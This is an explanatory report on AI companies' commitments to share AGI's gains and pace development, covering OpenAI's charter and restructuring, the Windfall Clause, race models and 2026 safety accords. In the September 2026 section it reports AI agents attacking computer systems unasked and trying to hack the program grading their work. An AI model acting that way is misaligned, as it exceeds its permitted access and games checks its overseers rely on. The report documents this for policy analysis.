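In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping. The parties would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In a draft announcement of March 2019, OpenAI added that it would merge with such an organisation even if its investors got nothing.

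The clause would have bound OpenAI only when it was losing, whereas a sharing agreement binds the winner. The clause offered rivals nothing if OpenAI won, and OpenAI got no promise from them in return. A merger might have given OpenAI some influence over the winner, but OpenAI would have had to negotiate for that influence when its bargaining position was weakest.

The clause's trigger is also hard to apply to a close race. It depends on a rival's chance of succeeding within two years, and several companies, including OpenAI, could meet that test at once. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and had the right values. The nonprofit's directors could have ordered the company to step aside. The attorneys general might have argued that ignoring the clause betrayed the charity's mission, but a rival or member of the public would have had little chance of enforcing it.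 OpenAI has never announced that it was applying the clause.

On 26 April, Altman (2026) set out OpenAI's new list in *Our principles*. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed out that it omitted the offer to step aside. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This could also slow a race, but the statement specifies no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to give up its own project. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles changed, but gave no reason for dropping the offer.

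The charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. The company had agreed to publish the charter as part of its 2025 settlement with California, but the settlement does not list changes to the charter among the events that require advance notice to the state. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for limits on superintelligence is a separate commitment.

### The cap on investors' returns

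OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because it could not raise enough in donations. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The nonprofit would own everything above the caps. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) quotes Altman's 2020 explanation that a successful AGI company might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe". He did not think one group of investors should have that.

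The cap also reduced the temptation to take risks, because investors who had reached it would gain nothing from further profit. OpenAI wrote that without a limit it might have an incentive to capture ever more value and deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors in late 2024. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that this money would become debt unless OpenAI restructured so that investors could own shares without profit caps. The public had no comparable way to penalize OpenAI for removing the cap.

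In OpenAI (2025)'s announcement of the new structure, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did with many strong companies. This fits the insurance argument, since a close race leaves less to insure against. But it also makes the cap cheaper to keep, because competition should hold profits down and returns of 100 times would be rare. Investors who wanted it removed presumably thought it might one day cost them something. (OpenAI had said that later investors would get lower caps, so a more ordinary success could have reached theirs.)

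The nonprofit received shares in place of the profits above the caps. It now owns about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the October 2025 valuation. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors and employees could have received at most $300 billion under the old caps. The figures below are this reference's own and ignore later changes in the nonprofit's shareholding.

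| Total paid out over time | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $350 billion | $50 billion | $91 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Under the deal, the nonprofit stood to gain more if OpenAI does moderately well, but it gave up most of its claim on the profits from an overwhelming victory, the outcome the profit cap was designed for. California's attorney general agreed not to object partly because OpenAI represented the deal as financially fair to the nonprofit. A deal can be fair at today's expected value and still remove the protection against an extreme outcome.

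### Microsoft's rights to AGI

When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to the company. Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI built AGI. Altman told Congress in 2023 that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern.

OpenAI would benefit from enforcing this promise, but Microsoft had an equally strong reason to resist, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers. The two companies also needed a definition of AGI that they could apply. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts press reports that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system could therefore have met the charter's definition of AGI, by outperforming people at most valuable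 work, without ending Microsoft's rights.

Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and won better terms in the same agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft's rights would cover models built after AGI, through 2032. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and said that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to be the end of the AGI clause, which had never been tested because OpenAI had never declared AGI.

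Microsoft, which can now pursue AGI independently, has a contractual right to some of what OpenAI builds after reaching AGI. That right is closer to a sharing agreement between competitors than anything in OpenAI's charter. Microsoft got it because it had something OpenAI needed, much as the Americans returned to negotiations with Britain in 1947 because they needed Britain's uranium.

### When the nonprofit used its power

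In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days, while most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but they could not keep the organisation together if they used it. Six years earlier, Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. That power proved decisive in 2023, but employees used it to defeat the board that was supposed to restrain the company.

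Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to the failed dismissal. By September 2024, Altman was planning to remove the nonprofit's control altogether, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. *Not for Private Gain*, by legal experts, nonprofit groups and former employees, asked the attorneys general to stop him. It argued that no amount of money would serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as control of a leading AI company. It also warned that under the proposed structure, shareholders could sue the company for neglecting profit, but no public official could enforce a duty to humanity.

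The attorneys general had real power over the outcome. Delaware law makes its attorney general the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, which in this case means "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) puts it. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring went ahead in October on conditions that included the following:

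- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair and at least one other director of the nonprofit must not sit on the company's board.

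These conditions do more to secure restraint than sharing. The safety committee can stop a release, but no condition fixes how much of the gains the public will receive beyond the nonprofit's shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit also keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up. The nonprofit must tell California 21 days before consenting to a change of control. The state does not have an automatic veto, though a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the memorandum.

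That decision would fall to people with duties on both sides. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review a year after the agreement, counts 11 directors of the nonprofit, of whom nine also sit on the company's board. Two bankers who joined in July 2026 sit on both. On 9 September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021. He joined the safety committee and will attend the company's board as a non-voting observer, the OpenAI Foundation announced. With the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, he makes up the required pair of separate directors. (Anthropic, a rival developer, uses a separate trust to influence who sits on its board.)

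Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The 2023 board arguably tried to, and its failure supports his conclusion more strongly than inaction would have. The events of 2025 suggest that outside officials can constrain the company more effectively than the board did. The attorneys general did not depend on OpenAI's staff, and the company needed them not to object to its restructuring. It will need them less once the restructuring is finished, although California can still investigate and go to court.

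### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves. California's attorney general declined to join the suit and refused to reconsider, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, because the three-year limit had expired. The jurors never got past the first question on their form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk's lawyer reserved the right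 to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

Musk was in an awkward position to enforce OpenAI's founding promises. OpenAI argued that he had wanted a for-profit company himself in 2017, had left when he did not get majority ownership and full control, and now ran a competitor. Altman had sent him a draft of the capped-profit announcement in March 2019. In his published reply, Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

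The time limit on objecting is a problem for anyone relying on a promise about AGI. OpenAI changed its structure in steps over several years, well before anyone could know whether it would win or what it would do if it won. Someone who waits to see whether the winner shares may find that the right to object to the earlier steps has expired.

### Wide access in place of a single winner

OpenAI's leaders say they have found a better way to keep the founding promise. Altman wrote in May 2025 that many people around the early OpenAI thought only a trusted few should have AI. He now wanted to give everyone powerful tools, with wide freedom in how to use them, and expected the good to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". He wanted to offer investors ordinary shares because meeting demand for these tools would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions.

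The principles of April 2026 present a choice between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and power being decentralised among people. Altman prefers decentralisation and adds that AI companies should not make the key decisions alone. Desmarais quotes a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. Altman proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring.

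OpenAI had voiced this idea by 2016, when Brockman argued that many AI agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. If that worked, nobody would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and there would be much less need for a promise to share one. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the German technology site heise online suggests less generously that Altman was responding to political pressure and the prospect of regulation.

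Access to a product gives people little power over the company that sells it. OpenAI decides which models to offer and can restrict or withdraw a service. Its 2025 agreement with Microsoft has a category for models intended only for internal use, so the public could have wide access to AI while OpenAI kept a much stronger model to itself. The company's stated mission has also become less specific. In its tax filings, OpenAI used to promise benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The 2024 filing, the latest Gioino examined, omits those words and "safely", and OpenAI promises in it only that AGI will benefit all of humanity. OpenAI said the new wording served the same goal.

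Altman also said in 2025 that he wanted to open-source very capable models. This kind of sharing would be harder to reverse, because OpenAI could not recall a model once others had copied it. But OpenAI would still choose whether to release each model, and a company about to win the race would have the most to lose by publishing its best system.

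## The Windfall Clause, Anthropic's trust and models of sharing the prize

When OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns, the public had no contract it could use to stop the change. The Windfall Clause proposes such a contract, in which an AI company would promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Researchers have since used formal models to study whether these promises would also make a race less reckless. DeepMind and Anthropic instead tried giving people outside the usual chain of command some say over the companies.

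### A promise that is cheap while victory looks unlikely

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, define a windfall as annual profits above about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Their illustrative clause works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

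| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The company would owe $488 billion, just under 10% of its profits. In 2018 Saudi Aramco was the only company with estimated profits above the first bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the third.

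They argue that the promise costs little when a company makes it. If a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing this amount every year from 2060 on, and discounted future costs by 10% a year, the expected cost was about $650 million. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million in cash. But the expected cost rises quickly as victory gets closer. By the same formula, a firm with a 20% chance of owing $488 billion a year, starting in ten years, would face an expected cost of about $340 billion.

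The legal case for signing also depends on a windfall being unlikely. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, and courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, expect corporate donations to be reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost when the company signs it. They compare it to share options, which can look modest when a company grants them and later make an executive billions. A company close to a windfall could not rely on this argument so easily.

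Once signed, the clause would be an ordinary contract if the bodies distributing the money took on duties in return. Otherwise, it could still bind the company under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets courts enforce some promises that others have reasonably relied on.

### Who gains from signing

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing could win a company public goodwill, help it recruit researchers who care about the social effects of their work, and make governments less likely to tax it heavily or seize its assets. The company would enjoy these benefits long before it had to pay. They cite as a precedent Union Minière, a Belgian company that made huge profits from Congolese uranium for the atomic bomb. Worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in 1946. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention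 to how much the company had made.

Protection from seizure resembles political insurance, except that it protects the winner from the public. A company that lost the race would receive nothing directly from a rival's clause, so it would still have good reason to fear losing.

No leading AI developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause by late 2026. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated that companies would be reluctant to sign. Directors answer to shareholders, so they should be less willing to sign as their company's prospects improve. The companies that matter most would therefore be the hardest to recruit, and recruiting them would get harder every year. A signature is also mild evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon.

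A winner might also avoid paying. The clause could cover subsidiaries, so that a company could not move its profits out of reach, and profits from selling its AI systems would also count. O'Keefe and colleagues are less confident about a company powerful enough to intimidate judges or lawmakers. Their suggestions include giving the distributors an ownership stake in the company and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court, though someone would still have to make the company hand over that AI.

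### Why racing teams cut corners

The Windfall Clause began as a way to spread wealth, but it might also affect how carefully companies behave before anyone has won. The standard starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone.

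A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins successfully and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can overtake it by choosing just under 0.3. That gives the second team nearly a 30% chance of success instead of none, so the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. The leader stops cutting at 0.2, because the second team would then have to abandon safety completely to win. At that level the leader wins the race, but the chance of disaster is 80%.

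If enmity is 0.5, the second team gives up sooner. Once the leader's safety falls to 0.4, winning would give the second team a 20% chance of success. Letting the leader win is just as good for the second team, because it then has a 40% chance of an outcome worth half as much. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The teams may know less than this. The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

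| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. Ignorance is always safest, because a team that can see a rival close behind knows that being careful could let the rival overtake it. Uncertainty about who will win, which makes insurance attractive, may therefore also make the race less dangerous.

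### Adding a pledge to the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise to donate a share τ of the prize. They also measure how much the firms dislike giving the money away, which they call donation enmity. At 0 a firm values a donated dollar as much as one it keeps, and at 1 it places no value on the donation at all. Writing d for donation enmity, the race now proceeds as if enmity were

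e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

A pledge lowers this figure because both winner and loser value the good causes it pays for. The gap between winning and losing gets smaller, and the second firm has less reason to take risks in order to win. The next table applies the model to a race with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, in which both firms have pledged half the prize:

| What a donated dollar is worth to the firms | Winner's safety | Expected value to the winner | Expected value to the loser |
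|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 80 cents | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 50 cents | 60% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 20 cents | 48% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Nothing | 40% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

At 80 cents, the winner gives away half the prize and still comes out ahead, because it is much more likely to have a prize to divide. At 20 cents, the race is slightly safer, but both firms would have preferred no pledge. If the firms don't care about the causes at all, the pledge shrinks the payoffs from winning and losing by the same proportion, so it does not make them more careful.

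Bova and colleagues consider the results encouraging. In their main example, two firms that do not yet know who is ahead would both gain by pledging the entire windfall if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. That seems a lot to expect of shareholders. The threshold is lower in more dangerous races, because avoiding disaster is then worth more to the firms.

The argument fails for a leader that is far enough ahead to be completely safe anyway, since the clause costs it money and brings no benefit. The argument also requires every competitor to join. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest a contract that takes effect only once all of them sign, so that no firm risks being the only one bound.

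Bova and colleagues call an early clause credible because firms that learn who is ahead would usually still prefer it to having no clause. This argument covers the period before anyone has won, when an agreement still protects the leader from disaster. A firm that has built a safe and dominant AI no longer needs that protection. They assume in their model that such a firm will pay, but acknowledge that it might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings.

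### Paying the loser directly

A promise to pay the runner-up could work even between firms that care only about their own profits, a case Bova and colleagues do not examine. With a lead of 0.2 again and enmity of 1, the leader has a 20% chance of getting everything if there is no deal. Suppose instead that each firm has promised the other 45% of the profits if it wins, and the leader chooses complete safety. The second firm could overtake by accepting a 20% risk of disaster, which would give it an 80% chance of keeping 55%, or 44% on average. It does better to let the leader win and collect 45%, which leaves the leader with a certain 55%.

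Neither firm has to be risk-averse for this to work, because the deal makes the total larger by preventing a disaster. In Forethought's model of a deal between great powers, the total was the same with or without a deal, so risk-neutral countries had nothing to gain from sharing. But if the runner-up expected the winner to keep everything, it would go back to cutting corners, and the leader would have to follow.

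*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result by a different method. If the follower receives half of the prize, the "suicide region", in which firms deploy a dangerous system too early, disappears. The paper names the Windfall Clause as a way to achieve this, but the original clause sends the money to good causes, so it would reassure a losing firm only to the extent that the firm cared about those causes.

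### What the models of 2026 add

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model of three labs to estimate how much the size of the prize matters. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Gan sets the model up so that the labs spend 50% of their computing power on this research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

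In this baseline, the winner takes half of the labs' combined value as a prize, and all the labs, including the winner, split the other half equally. The winner ends up with two-thirds of the total and each loser with a sixth. If the prize is only a quarter of the total, the winner gets half and each loser a quarter. The labs then cut their research to about 8% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. Raising the prize to three-quarters of the total raises that chance to 81%.

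Sharing does not remove all of the danger, because each lab still ignores the risk it poses to the others. When finishing early has no effect on who wins the prize, the chance of catastrophe is 12%, compared with 6% under a common rule that sets the pace for every lab. The prize also matters less if AI is safer to begin with. When the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, taking speed out of the contest closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 91% in the baseline. Gan presents these figures as illustrations, and they depend on assumptions nobody can yet measure, such as how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

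A lab can achieve little alone. If one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This supports Bova and colleagues, who insist that everyone should sign.

Two other models cover agreements between the companies themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms can pause while safety research catches up, but a permanent agreement to pace their work breaks down when the danger is low, because racing is more profitable. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) considers private deals. The companies would have to agree on how to divide intellectual property and the gains from joint work, write this into a contract without first revealing their secrets, and build a way to check on each other. Having few competitors makes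 partners easier to find and breaches easier to notice, but each deal would still be costly to set up.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

If money is a poor guarantee because the winner can stop paying, the leader might instead share something that keeps its rival strong. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race between two states in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Its example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy and those countries give up nuclear weapons.

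In Stafford and Trager's model, regular cash payments would fail because the leader would eventually be so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the payments would stop. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. In the model, such deals can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

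When the rewards for coming first are high, the two states can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If the laggard is too far behind, it cannot force the leader to make a deal.

Sharing technology could also make a race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with an advantage of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5 is 80% safe. If it gave away half that advantage and the laggard kept racing, its safety would fall to 40%. The laggard's restraint therefore matters as much as the leader's willingness to share. Some critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly complain that help with civilian nuclear programs has spread knowledge useful for weapons.

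Gan is more favourable to unconditional sharing, but only in an extreme case. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. Delaying publication or keeping some research private would bring back part of the race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

### DeepMind's ethics board

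O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the Windfall Clause leaves control of advanced AI in private hands. Any shares a company paid out under the clause would carry no votes. DeepMind's founders had tried to address the question of control several years earlier, when they sold their company to Google in January 2014 and obtained a promise of an ethics board. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would put this board in control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

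Google never published the agreement or named the board's members. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more independence, including a legal structure similar to a nonprofit's, but The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse it. Afterwards they depended on Google for money and computers, much as Britain depended on American aid when it gave up its atomic veto. The terms were secret, like those of the Quebec Agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether Google was keeping to them.

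### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, made its arrangement more public. In September 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that let it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number would grow with time and as Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years.

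Anthropic selected the first five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Unlike a profit pledge, the trust gives people other than investors a say before any windfall, so the trustees can use their power now and find out whether it works.

Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and let a large enough majority of shareholders change it, or its powers, without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, but Anthropic did not say in its announcement how large it would be. Mexico's judges had similar protection until one coalition could gather the votes to amend the constitution. Investors would have the strongest reason to seek the required majority if the trust ever kept them from making an enormous profit.

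The trust's early choices for the board included Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Two of the first five trustees left within a year of the announcement. Jason Matheny left to avoid conflicts with his work as head of RAND, a research organisation, and Paul Christiano left to join the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Choosing respected executives as directors is much easier than overruling a chief executive whom the staff support, which OpenAI's board failed to do in 2023.

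The trust also shares control with very few people. Neither a competitor that lost the race nor a foreign government would have a seat. The company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but the trust agreement gives no such right to the public, whose interests the trustees are supposed to protect.

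## The agreements of 2026 among AI companies and governments

Anthropic designed its trust alone, as OpenAI had done with its charter. Between September and December 2026, however, the leading AI companies and several governments made joint commitments or proposed commitments for everyone to adopt. The race was close at the time, and under the insurance argument, competitors with nearly even odds should be the most willing to share the winnings. The companies and governments promised to test their systems, report accidents and, in a few cases, slow down, but none of them publicly offered losers any part of the winner's money, technology or decision rights.

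### How close the race was

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Asia Society estimated that Chinese models were only two to three months behind.

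Test scores also suggest that the leading companies are close. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one index, and the best score has lately risen by about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, beat OpenAI's earlier record by 5 points, or about four months of progress at that rate. By 17 November a newer OpenAI model had roughly drawn level, according to Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company could be further ahead with one it has kept private.

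The value of a lead depends on how much luck could still change the gap between two rivals. The illustrative figures below assume that luck shifts this gap by a normally distributed amount, with a standard deviation of either 6 or 12 months.

| Leader's head start | Chance of finishing first if luck typically shifts the gap by 12 months | Chance if luck typically shifts it by 6 months |
|---|---|---|
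| 2.5 months | 58% | 66% |
| 6 months | 69% | 84% |
| 12 months | 84% | 98% |

In Forethought's model, a country with logarithmic utility should accept an even split unless its chance of winning is above about 92%. The United States would accept in every case except the last, where it has a 12-month lead and the race depends little on luck. With square-root utility, the threshold falls to 70%, and the United States would accept in three of the six cases. The American companies are closer to one another in the race than they are to China, so they have the stronger reason to want insurance against losing.

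Amodei thinks AI progress has sped up drastically since the summer because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If that continued, a developer with a lead of a few months might get too far ahead for the others to catch up. Otherwise, a race this close might end without an outright winner.

### The September agreements

Amodei set out this worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026. He also described an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

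He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

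Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, and the others get a safer race but no insurance against losing it.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both supported the call to slow down. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He compared this to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026). The comparison also fits because airlines that cooperate on safety still keep their own profits.

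Two weeks later President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so despite its title the accord covers ordinary frontier models. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control they accepted:

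1. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", and the signatories' only joint duty is to meet regularly and update safety standards. According to the text, it may one day make sense to turn the four layers into law. For now the accord is voluntary, so an auditor who found a serious failure could not use it to stop a release.

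The internal team may not have much power either. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, seemed to consider the job done.

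### Paris, Manchester and the essays of 30 November

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

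The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord, so they were not rejecting all voluntary safety promises. France and Canada are unlikely to win the race and would gain from any promise by the winner to share. But like the developing countries in the seabed negotiations, they have to persuade front-runners who did not take part in the talks.

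On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue while it chairs the G20, whose members include the United States and China, in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). "Beneficial use" leaves room for sharing, as did the duty to share the benefits of the seabed, which never specified an amount. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so the proposal has no backing in British law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*).

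On the same day, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to his September essay. He asks for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

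Anthropic also took three steps on its own. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If two companies are level and luck typically shifts the gap by six months, a six-week delay to one of them alone lowers its chance of finishing first from 50% to 41%. With Forethought's payoffs, in which the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser 1, the delay lowers that company's expected payoff by about 910 units. A promise to give away 10% of a victory would lower it by 500. On these figures, a company that can accept the delay can also accept a modest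 promise to share, even if it is indifferent to risk.

Anthropic may have lost much less than that from the delay. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. If the company fell behind by only those few days, its average loss would be about 55 units, far less than it would lose from the pledge. If a delay prevents an accident, that benefit can also offset the loss.

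Anthropic relies partly on competition for staff to get rivals to follow its example. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practices. Competition for staff gives a company a reason to behave well as long as it needs to hire people. A winner whose AI did most of its work would need fewer recruits and have less to fear from their disapproval.

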